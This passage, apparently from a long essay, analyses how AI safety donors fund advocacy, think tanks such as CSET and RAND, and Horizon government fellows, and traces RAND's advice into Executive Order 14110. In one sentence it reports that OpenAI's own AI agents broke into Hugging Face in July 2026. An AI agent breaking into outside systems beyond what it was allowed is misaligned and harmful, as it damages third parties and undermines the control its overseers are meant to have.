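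Other advocacy groups outlived CAIP. Green-Lowe thought Americans for Responsible Innovation was better placed to win support for moderate measures, such as more money for NIST to write voluntary standards. The group has built a large team in Washington. It also works on harms that AI already causes, which gives it more to discuss with aides who doubt the catastrophic risks.

The Secure AI Project worked on state legislatures instead. It co-sponsored California's SB 53 (outside groups can formally sponsor bills there) and worked closely with the legislators behind New York's RAISE Act. Both are now law. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the California law already requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days. The New York law takes effect in January 2027 and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Many people worked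 on these bills, so the project deserves only part of the credit. Still, these are binding laws of roughly the kind that RAND may analyze but cannot campaign for. CAIP had avoided the states because Congress could overrule them. Congress still could, but it has passed no comparable law.

### Are there too many researchers?

Green-Lowe's appeal for donations opened a series of posts arguing that people worried about AI spend too much on research and too little on advocacy. He used public websites and job profiles to count 202.5 full-time AI governance researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in the United States, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* repeats this ratio.

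The ratio of researchers to advocates stays fairly similar under different rules for who counts. Green-Lowe left out CAIP's own ten staff, who were about to lose their jobs, and counting them all as advocates lowers the ratio to 3.1. He also left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, and counting them as researchers raises the original ratio to 4.0. Job titles are a bigger problem, because he counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, but many of them also brief officials, as RAND's fellows do for a fifth of their time. Green-Lowe allowed for some of this and still got a ratio of almost three to one. He did not publish the list of people, so the ratio is hard to check further.

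Whether three to one is too many is a separate question. Green-Lowe compared researchers to surveyors and advocates to carpenters. One surveyor can help a thousand carpenters a great deal, but is not much help to two. The comparison works for research that can matter only if Congress acts on it, but less well for a study like RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which specialists adopted without anyone lobbying for it. Green-Lowe's stronger complaint was that most governance research never addresses specific laws, so advocates could not use it anyway.

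CAIP's staff also roughly estimated that less than 3 percent of AI safety money goes to direct advocacy. Published grants suggested less than 2 percent, but funders may choose not to disclose political gifts, and individuals do not have to disclose theirs. The estimate's author thought the true share could be anywhere from 1 to 15 percent.

The number of advocates provides a rough check on the 3 percent estimate. CAIP cost about $160,000 per employee, so 56 advocates would cost about $9 million a year, or perhaps $18 million at better-paying groups. That is 1.6 to 3.3 percent of the roughly $550 million that the main AI safety funders gave in 2025, so the estimate is plausible. But most of that money pays for technical research, which needs expensive computers and engineers. Advocates make up more than a fifth of the people who work on AI governance in the United States. Advocacy is a small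 part of the field by either measure, but the 3 percent figure makes it look more neglected than it is.

### Why funders are cautious

A bad research paper usually wastes only its funding, but bad advocacy can do lasting damage. If one party comes to see AI safety as the other party's cause, a bill that both might have supported may never pass. A badly written law could stay on the books for decades because Congress rarely repeals anything, which is also what made Congress attractive to CAIP.

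The source of the money can make an issue partisan too. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) explains that right-of-center groups benefit from right-of-center donors and European groups from European ones. Some conservative groups that might do good work on AI were a poor fit for Good Ventures. A large donor can therefore harm an advocacy group by funding it, even if the donor asks for nothing in return.

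Advocates have answers to this. CAIP worked with offices of both parties, and one of the two candidates it endorsed was Republican congressman Tom Kean Jr. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that AI policy is already partisan and the current rules are already flawed, so staying quiet protects very little. That may be true, but advocacy could still make the situation worse, and it matters a good deal who does it.

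Funders also worry that a weak group will use up officials' patience. CAIP estimated that the average congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If so, one poor half-hour meeting could use up that year's time. Advocates reply that attention can grow, and Foster did go to other AI safety events after CAIP's demonstration. The head of CeSIA adds that people rarely change their minds after one conversation, so officials need to hear the same message from several independent sources. Funders tend to see the second or third group as duplication. Repetition can help, but only if the groups are good at advocacy. Funders can reasonably ask more of an advocacy group's leaders than of a research group's, but turning an advocacy group down without telling its director what was wrong is harder to defend.

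### The new money

Funding for AI safety has grown very fast since CAIP closed. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building up the field, and projects more than $1 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving committed about as much in August 2026 as in all of 2025. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives estimates for the other main funders and a slightly different figure for Coefficient Giving.

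| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |

The total more than triples, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which did the most for groups like CAIP, expects to give slightly less. The grants Coefficient Giving highlights are nearly all for technical work. They include $160 million for Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving that will research alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The growth so far may have done little to help anyone who wants to lobby Congress.

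Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that new AI wealth could add "$40-ish billion" a year to American philanthropy. The figure uses an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets, and it assumes that the owners spend 10 percent of those assets each year. At 5 percent, the legal minimum for a private foundation, the figure would be under $20 billion. The money would go to every kind of cause, and Berger said he had basically no idea how much would come through Coefficient Giving.

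Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the two listings to create the world's largest charitable organizations. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity. Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) estimates that the company's pledge would be worth about $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion.

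Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Stan's example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit lab that OpenAI brought in after its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The grant shows what philanthropy can pay for, but it is a weaker example of the dependence Stan describes, because most of Coefficient Giving's money to date has come from a Facebook fortune. The greater danger is with the next wave of donors, whose wealth is in AI companies. A serious accident could lower AI share prices and so cut the budgets of the groups investigating it. A group that lobbied for a law costly to AI companies would also be asking its donors to act against their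 own financial interests. Tallinn has been willing to do that, but nobody knows how many of the new donors will be.

This has happened to founders before. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, a large new fund for projects of this kind disappeared with it, and people who had left their jobs to start something had to compete for much less money. Because RAND has government contracts, it would survive a fall in AI shares more easily than a new group would, though CAST relies heavily on gifts. Founders can partly protect themselves by asking for several years of funding at the start. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI.

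### Founders, managers or money?

Coefficient Giving thinks good people are now scarcer than money. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025), by the head of its AI governance team, explains that no significant project is doing most of the work the team would like to fund, because nobody suitable has applied. One of the gaps it lists is policy advice and advocacy in neglected countries. The team therefore sometimes designs an organization itself and looks for someone to run it.

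In September 2026 Coefficient Giving turned this into a public call for founders. Its *Project Tailwind* describes scouts who look for talent and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three sizes of grant: $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, $2 million to $20 million to launch the organization, and eventually $20 million to $200 million or more to expand it. CAIP's whole annual budget would have fit within the smallest of these. Tailwind might still not have funded CAIP, because the call is for work on catastrophic risk in general and doesn't commit to funding lobbying.

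The people who assess grants are scarce as well. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that there are only 30 to 60 worldwide. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, predicts that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If the organization hires one fewer grantmaker, that money usually goes unspent for another year.

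One reader of the post, who sometimes assesses grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was puzzled by this and named five established groups, including METR, that could each use another $10 million. The post's author, who leads a team of grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, replied that such a group might be waiting for a review or looking for other donors to avoid relying on one, or that its next project might be good but not good enough to fund. The first reason supports the claim that grantmakers are scarce. The other two show that a group can be short of money while its largest funder has plenty.

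Managers may be the hardest people to find. According to the same reply, Coefficient Giving can hire only so many young grantmakers before it needs more experienced people to supervise them. CAIP had the same problem on a smaller scale when it hired faster than it could manage while its director was doing three jobs. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* asks whether there are enough talented operators to absorb a windfall that could support 5,000 organizations the size of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Funders also hire from the same small group of people as the organizations they fund. For example, Coefficient Giving recently hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

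Founders and managers seem scarcer than money for research groups. Lobbying groups probably still need money, and it has to come from people who do not mind losing the tax deduction or seeing their names in the press. An individual with $5 million can therefore fund work that Good Ventures cannot easily fund. In 2025 Open Philanthropy estimated that the opportunities it recommended to outside donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal grants for AI safety, partly because they fell outside what Good Ventures could or would support. Open Philanthropy was trying to attract those donors, so its estimate may be too high.

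The donor would still have to find someone to run the group, and a good founder may be better off working inside an existing organization. Coefficient Giving warns applicants to Tailwind that some projects belong in one, since it may already have the expertise, relationships and reputation the project needs. It also invites founders to propose new teams within existing organizations.

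## New centers inside trusted hosts, and advisers placed in government

A new team inside an existing organization is a compromise between giving to RAND and founding another CAIP. The donor can use the host's name, payroll and legal status without having to accept its existing research questions. A donor can also pay the salaries of experts placed in a congressional office or federal agency. Open Philanthropy tried both approaches before its first large gift to RAND.

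### A think tank at Georgetown

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. The center would advise the government on how new technologies affect security, starting with AI. The sum was large by the funder's standards at the time, partly because a new center needs a long commitment to get started.

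In its write-up of the grant, Open Philanthropy predicted more frequent calls for government action as AI advanced. Whether such action helped would depend on details nobody could foresee in 2019, so it made sense to invest in officials' understanding. The funder also thought people in defense and foreign policy focused too much on keeping a technological lead over other countries. A lead does not prevent accidents, and racing for one could make them more likely or tempt a country to strike first.

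The write-up does not compare CSET with RAND or any other established center, but its criticism of the national security world suggests why a new center appealed to the funder. Established centers get most of their questions from the officials whose outlook the funder hoped to broaden.

CSET's founders nevertheless came mostly from that world. Matheny, the director, had run IARPA, and Open Philanthropy had checked his reputation with leaders in defense, intelligence and policymaking. Dewey Murdick, who led the data team, had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security. William Hannas had been the chief China science analyst in the CIA's open-source branch. Michael Sulmeyer had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon, and Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, came from Open Philanthropy. CAIP's founders,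 by contrast, had no political experience. Georgetown's name surely helped, but much of CSET's early credibility must have come from its staff.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged several risks in the grant. People understood advanced AI so poorly that it might be too early to give officials useful advice. CSET might also draw attention to AI and security in a way that led to regulation too soon, which could do harm, although Open Philanthropy believed the center shared its caution. (CAIP opened four years later to seek AI regulation.) New organizations also run into unexpected problems. The case for the grant relied heavily on Matheny, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

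### After Matheny left

Matheny left for the White House in March 2021, a little over two years into the five-year grant, and Murdick took over at CSET.

In August 2021 CSET announced that Open Philanthropy, its main funder, had given it another $42 million, bringing its total funding for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million. Open Philanthropy records the August grant as $38.92 million over three years, so CSET's figure may include other support. By then CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant had been a risk and the new one was a validation. He also said the money let researchers choose important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables. Matheny later valued much the same freedom in the gifts to RAND.

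This is the best available evidence on whether a donor's investment in a center led by Matheny outlasts his departure. CSET kept its funder and continued to grow. But Murdick was one of Matheny's founding hires and had worked at the same intelligence agency, so this was an unusually easy change of leader. Having its founder in the White House probably helped CSET's standing too. The episode is still somewhat reassuring for donors, particularly if the center has a capable deputy.

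CSET's best-known work is on computer chips. CSET's *2023 Annual Report* says the center helped lay the groundwork for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which put billions of dollars into the US chip supply. It also says CSET's research informed several administrations' thinking about how to keep chipmaking equipment from China. CSET is describing its own influence, and many other people wanted both policies.

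If the account is roughly right, the result is slightly odd for Open Philanthropy, which had worried about a single-minded pursuit of technological superiority. The center it founded became known for work that helped the United States stay ahead of China. Many effective altruists nonetheless favor chip controls. They cite China's interest in military AI and its lack of guardrails on research, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

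### Who pays for CSET now

The 2023 report listed Open Philanthropy as having given more than $100 million. No other donor had given more than $6 million. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists only donors who gave during 2025, and neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving is among them. The largest gifts, of $1 million or more, came from Craig Falls, an individual donor, and from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Hewlett Foundation gave six-figure sums. Apple, the defense contractor Leidos and the chipmaker Nvidia gave less.

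The funder may still be interested in CSET despite the missing name. The 2021 money was meant to last through 2025, so the final payment may have come earlier, and CSET's *Funding Policy* still lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor in its highest tier. But the center's earlier funding averaged more than $14 million a year, and the gifts listed for 2025 total at least $2.4 million, though the true total could be much higher because the top tier has no upper limit. CSET may also have had savings. Still, it looks as though the center has to raise money much as an independent group would.

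CSET sells companies and foundations memberships in CSET Forum, whose higher levels include private briefings from researchers. CSET requires its employees to disclose outside interests and can take them off a project, but those rules cover the employees' conflicts of interest, not the donors'. Nvidia, which sells the chips whose export CSET studies, gave less than $15,000, too little to worry about much, but Google's gift was not small. Critics disliked CSET's dependence on one foundation, but for years that foundation's funding meant CSET didn't have to ask technology companies for money.

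CSET's work has also broadened. CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025) announced that Toner would take the role in September 2025, when Murdick stepped down. In the 2025 report, Toner names four priorities for the following year: the US and Chinese technology industries, the responsible use of AI in national security, a tool for mapping scientific research, and the security and governance of the most advanced AI. An AI safety donor would probably pay for the last and might find the others useful but less urgent.

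### The Horizon fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people who know about AI, biotechnology and other new technologies and helps them find positions in government or at think tanks. The Horizon Fellowship then funds them for one to two years of full-time work. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows. Horizon's founders ran the program as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they had their own legal entity.

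The program became widely known in October 2023 through the Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). Horizon was then paying more than a dozen AI fellows. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI legislation with majority leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring companies to get a license to build advanced AI, had one who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows were at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at RAND and CSET.

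By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner. The conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows. Few advocacy groups could place people in so many offices of both parties. Horizon probably can because it offers free help rather than promoting a bill. Remco Zwetsloot, its co-founder and director, told Bordelon that ideally every relevant office would have its own permanent experts, and that he hoped fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary.

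Horizon's budget has grown beyond the initial $3 million. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, compiled from tax filings, lists about $30 million in grants from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of that in 2023. More than half of the total came through the National Philanthropic Trust and similar charities, which don't have to name the donors behind a grant. Coefficient Giving has used the same trust to support RAND, so it may have given more to Horizon than the filings show.

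### Whom do the fellows work for?

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have specific policy interests. He said they also should not draft laws or educate lawmakers on subjects where their funders might gain. He thought the AI industry was placing its own staff in Congress to write the rules for AI.

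Open Philanthropy was the link to the industry. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the CSET grants and most of the AI gifts to RAND, sat on Anthropic's board. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that fellows and other experts with the same funder would promote licensing rules that only the leading companies could afford to meet.

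Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship does not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or steer fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work, not an investment, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Levine also argued that rules for the most advanced models would cost rich companies more than small ones. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy, and in 2025 he moved his stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

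These replies address the suspicion of a profit motive fairly well. They are a weaker answer to Stretton's point about policy interests, because a donor can want a particular law for unselfish reasons and still have a stake in what a fellow writes. Open Philanthropy plainly had goals for AI policy. Bordelon also found a program document from August 2022 that said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. The same document said that the program valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The wording about shared interests was no longer on Horizon's page when Bordelon looked.

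The fellows' views differ, and some have published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI and against heavy regulation. It is harder to tell what they do at work. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana hosted a fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. The Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill and got no answer, and Banks could easily have wanted such a bill anyway.

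David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman and former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, proposed the simpler remedy of fully disclosing where fellows come from. Horizon partly does this by naming fellows and their hosts on its website. But Zwetsloot did not tell Bordelon what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, and the donors behind the pass-through charities are mostly unknown.

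### The law that allows outside employees into government

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) lets a federal agency borrow an expert from a university, a nonprofit or another level of government. Under an agreement between the agency and the employer, the expert works for the agency for a fixed period and keeps their original job. The employer can continue to pay the expert's salary, with or without repayment from the government.

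Cui, Ho and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing by Assignment* that Congress wrote the law mainly to strengthen state and local governments. Within about five years, federal agencies were using it to staff themselves. In 2022, borrowed employees filled nearly one in eight positions at the National Science Foundation. They skip the usual competitive hiring process and may keep a salary well above government pay, but ethics laws mostly treat them as federal employees.

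Bordelon and the Examiner write that the act also covers Horizon's fellows in Congress. Cui and colleagues describe the act as a way into federal agencies, so the congressional fellows may serve under different rules.

Other funders had drawn complaints about the practice before AI safety donors did. The Washington Times (2022) reported that Eric Schmidt's firm was paying for White House science staff through the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit. Senator Chuck Grassley then began reviewing how agencies used the act. In July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, wrote to four agencies about the act's use for AI.

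In the letter to the Commerce Department, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz noted that Executive Order 14110 had required more than 100 actions but that agencies had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. He suggested that borrowed staff had done much of the work and might be serving their funders rather than the public. Citing a newspaper report, he wrote that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council and the departments of Defense and Commerce. He concluded from this that large AI companies were shaping federal policy from the inside.

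Cruz's inference from the hiring figures is weak because, as his own letter acknowledges, existing employees could have done the work. Moskovitz's foundation is also not an AI company. But Cruz was right that the records are poor, since agencies do not have to report these assignments to the government's personnel office. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 2022 that the personnel office did not know how often agencies used the act. The auditors also saw advantages in the act. Cruz's own committee had hosted a Horizon fellow and later hired that person full-time, though Bordelon does not say which party's staff the fellow joined.

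### Ben Buchanan's assignment

Ben Buchanan directed CSET's research on AI and cybersecurity. After Matheny joined the White House, he used the act to bring Buchanan in to help with AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes the assignment, using paperwork the Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month.

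So taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET, paid for Buchanan's work, whereas Cruz described talent that agencies obtain at no cost. His loyalty is still a concern, because he had a job waiting at a center that depended on one donor, and the center's founder had hired him. The Examiner adds that Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports to China, and that Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, later urged the Trump administration to keep such limits.

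Buchanan answered that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and reported only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that Presidents Biden and Trump had both used the act to hire AI experts.

The timeline supports Buchanan's side. Anthropic sent its letter in 2025, years after the first controls, and CSET was publishing on AI chips before Anthropic existed. Buchanan also did not go back to the donor-funded job. *Ben Buchanan*, a short biography from the Knight First Amendment Institute, records that he stayed at the White House for all four years of Biden's term and now teaches at Johns Hopkins. The Examiner cautions that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that is probably how they had influence here. Open Philanthropy had paid for the center where people who thought seriously about chips could build careers and become known to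 the next administration, so it did not need to tell Buchanan what to think about them.

### What a donor gains and gives up

A center like CSET has much of what donors like about RAND, including a respected name and, if it hires well, staff who already know the officials they hope to advise. Its founder can also choose the first subjects and the first team. But it lacks RAND's long-term agreements with agencies that send questions and pay for the answers, so it has no steady income to fall back on when its main donor stops giving.

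A university center also gives up most of the political freedom that a group like CAIP has. CSET says that it does not advocate for policies or lobby for specific actions. Its staff can still criticize policy bluntly, as three of its researchers did in 2025 when they wrote in The Hill that Congress would be shooting itself in the foot if it stopped states from regulating AI. But the center could not then lobby Congress to vote against the bill, as CAIP could have.

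Fellowships get knowledge into an office faster than reports do, and some of it stays, because offices often hire their fellows when the funding ends. But the host decides what a fellow does, so the donor has to give up control over the work. Horizon's defense against the conflict-of-interest charge depends on this, and a donor who tried to direct the fellows would prove Stretton right. Fellowships are therefore a good use of money for a donor who thinks officials know too little about AI, but not for one who already has a particular law in mind.

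The choice of office also affects how long an adviser's influence lasts. An adviser to a president usually leaves when the president does, and the next administration can undo the work, as the Trump administration did when it rescinded a Biden-era rule on chip exports. A fellow who becomes a career civil servant may have less influence at first but more time to use it.

More donors can also afford to fund fellowships. A $5 million gift would have been minor for CSET, which started with $55 million, but it would pay for more fellows than Horizon had in its first group.

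## How quickly and how cheaply money becomes advice

Donors who think dangerous AI could arrive within a few years want their money to produce advice for officials soon, and RAND's supporters can point to a very fast example. Open Philanthropy made its first large gift to RAND in April 2023. On 19 September, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations about AI and biological weapons. On 30 October, 41 days later, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which covered most of the same subjects. Going by these dates alone, the gift led to federal policy in less than seven months. At that point, CAIP had been open for less than five months and had not yet made its first professional hires.

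The sequence doesn't prove that the gift led to the advice or that the advice led to the order.

### Six recommendations and one order

Alstott (2023) warned in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* that without safeguards, AI would eventually let one person cause a pandemic. Senator Ted Cruz later wrote in a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. The text of the order, available from GovInfo, only partly supports this claim.

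| What Alstott recommended | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Owners of very large computing clusters (more than 10,000 advanced chips, for example) must report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large computations | Made owners report clusters. Told the Commerce Department to propose rules on foreign customers of US cloud companies. Set no security standard for clusters |
| Developers of the most powerful models must protect them from theft | Made developers tell the government how they protect them |
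| Independent assessors must review these models before, during and after training, and unsafe ones could be held back | Made developers report the results of their own safety tests. Gave nobody the power to hold a model back |
| Companies and agencies get a safe harbor, or legal protection, for sharing safety problems | Nothing in the section on safety and security |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA, and of machines that make it, must check their customers | Told officials to encourage such checks, and to make federally funded researchers buy from sellers that follow the guidance |
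| Sellers must screen DNA above a certain length (50 base pairs, for example) for dangerous sequences | Put screening in the same guidance, without setting a length |

The order covered five of the six subjects, mostly in a weaker form. Alstott wanted companies to guard their models and submit to outside review, whereas the order mostly made them report what they were already doing. The law probably explains some of the difference. The reporting requirements rested on the Defense Production Act, which the Commerce Department uses to survey industries that matter for defense, but an outside review with the power to stop a release would probably have needed a new law.

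Alstott suggested that the security rules should cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, several times more than any earlier system had used, and the order used the same number for its reporting rules. Many people in 2023 wanted developers to report on powerful models, but the choice of a threshold is fairly arbitrary, so the shared number is better evidence of contact than the shared subjects. Alstott may have proposed the number to the White House, or he may have heard it from officials who were already drafting the order.

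The thresholds for clusters are much further apart. A leading AI chip in 2023 could perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the order's limit of 10²⁰ equaled about 100,000 chips, ten times Alstott's example.

### Who wrote section 4?

According to Cruz's letter, Politico reported in December 2023 that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which covers safety and security. RAND's spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz also wrote that Matheny had acknowledged, a few days before the signing, that RAND helped with the drafting.

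These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If a researcher sends an official ten pages of proposed text, one person can fairly call it a substantial draft and another an initial recommendation. The official may then keep nearly all of it or almost none. The important question is how much of RAND's wording survived, and answering it would require the drafts.

Sella Nevo, who then ran RAND's Meselson Center, told VentureBeat that neither he nor the center knew about the order or was directly involved in it. He thought the center's work might have indirectly influenced other parts of the order, but not its security rules. He pointed out that the provisions on protecting model weights followed commitments AI companies had made months before RAND's report on the subject. He also found Politico's tone conspiratorial, since giving policymakers research and analysis is RAND's job.

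Nevo was right about the commitments. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), dated 21 July, records that seven companies had promised to test their systems before release, share information about risks and protect unreleased weights, and that the administration was already developing an executive order. Alstott's testimony came two months later, so it can't have started work on the order, though RAND's private advice may have begun earlier.

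RAND was also one of many contributors. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) describes months of meetings with technology executives, scientists and civil society groups. Biden's cabinet discussed AI at two meetings, and so did his science advisory council. The American Civil Liberties Union pressed for protection against biased algorithms. Good Morning America reports that former president Barack Obama consulted company leaders, advocates and academics to inform the administration's approach. RAND reportedly contributed mainly to one section of a long order that also covered privacy, immigration and workers' rights.

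Some of Alstott's ideas were public before RAND could have done much with the gift. On 8 March 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023) suggested that the government consider tracking high-performance computing hardware and creating a regulatory framework for AI. That April, Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the gift, published a personal list of policies, *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023). It proposed licenses for large clusters, security requirements, independent testing and a narrow safe harbor that would let companies cooperate on safety without breaking competition law. He wrote that none of the ideas were his own. So four of Alstott's six recommendations closely resembled ideas on a public list from five months earlier. At most, the gift helped people develop existing ideas and get them to the White House.

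### Did the access belong to RAND?

Matheny and Alstott had both recently worked for the White House they were advising. Matheny served there from March 2021 to June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner. Alstott had worked with him at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and joined RAND in 2022. Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny had brought into the White House, became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023, according to a podcast on Audioboom. White House officials would probably have returned Matheny's and Alstott's calls wherever they worked.

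Alstott may not have fully left the government. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), the record of the September hearing, describes him as a RAND scientist and an expert for the National Science Foundation. The other witnesses were Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and Dewey Murdick, who then led CSET. Senator Maggie Hassan, who chaired the hearing, introduced all three as former government officials. CSET had an expert testify alongside RAND's, though it was less than five years old and RAND was 75.

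All this suggests that the people mattered more than the institution in this case. RAND gave Matheny and Alstott salaries, colleagues, and time to work on AI policy outside government, but a donor could have provided those things at CSET or a new group. It is uncertain whether the two would have joined a new group, though, and an institution's ability to attract such people is part of what a donor pays for.

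A fair comparison would need two teams with similar government experience, one at an established center and one at a new organization, working on the same subject under the same administration. Comparing RAND with CAIP in 2023 is far from fair because CAIP's founders had no political experience. CSET is a better match for RAND because Matheny led both. Open Philanthropy funded CSET in January 2019, and the first major controls on chip exports to China, which its research may have influenced, came three years and nine months later, in October 2022. But those years included a change of administration and came before the public alarm about AI that followed ChatGPT, while the RAND gift arrived just as the White House was looking for ideas.

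Staff numbers are a better measure of speed because they depend less on politics. CSET had more than 50 full-time staff about two and a half years after its launch. CAST, RAND's AI center, had about 75 within three years of its two predecessors' start. CAST grew somewhat faster, but it began as two centers and could draw on colleagues elsewhere in RAND. A well-funded new center inside a university seems able to grow almost as fast as one inside RAND.

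### What was left after January 2025

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Cruz's letter quotes an April 2024 RAND paper that warned the order "could be overturned by a new president" and urged Congress to consider more permanent laws.

Part of the order had barely taken effect when Trump rescinded it. The Commerce Department had sent some companies a mandatory survey, according to the law firm Covington & Burling, but did not propose a standing rule until September 2024. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* describes the proposal, which would require quarterly reports from model developers and cluster owners and kept the order's 10²⁶ threshold. Commerce still had not finalized the rule when the order was rescinded, so the government took much longer to write it than RAND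 and everyone else took to contribute to the order.

Several of the ideas have since returned. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) described the Trump administration as close to adopting many of the Biden-era policies it had criticized. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in the 2023 order, but companies' participation is voluntary and the main concern is cyberattacks. Developers may give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before other trusted partners get it. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) likewise concludes that the policy focuses on cybersecurity and national security rather than AI safety more broadly.

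The origins of early government access to models are the easiest to trace. Alondra Nelson, a former Biden official, told KNKX (2026) that the "exact same sort of preview" had existed at the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up within NIST. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give NIST access to major new models before release. Lawfare reports that the Commerce Department signed further testing agreements with leading labs in 2026, this time through NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

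The 2026 order also creates a clearinghouse for information about AI-related vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse is close in purpose to Alstott's fourth recommendation, which is missing from section 4 of Biden's order, but it covers only cybersecurity. A presidential memorandum three days later told agencies to work with industry on securing data centers and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration also recently required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which is similar to Alstott's idea of holding back a dangerous model. DNA screening is still not mandatory.

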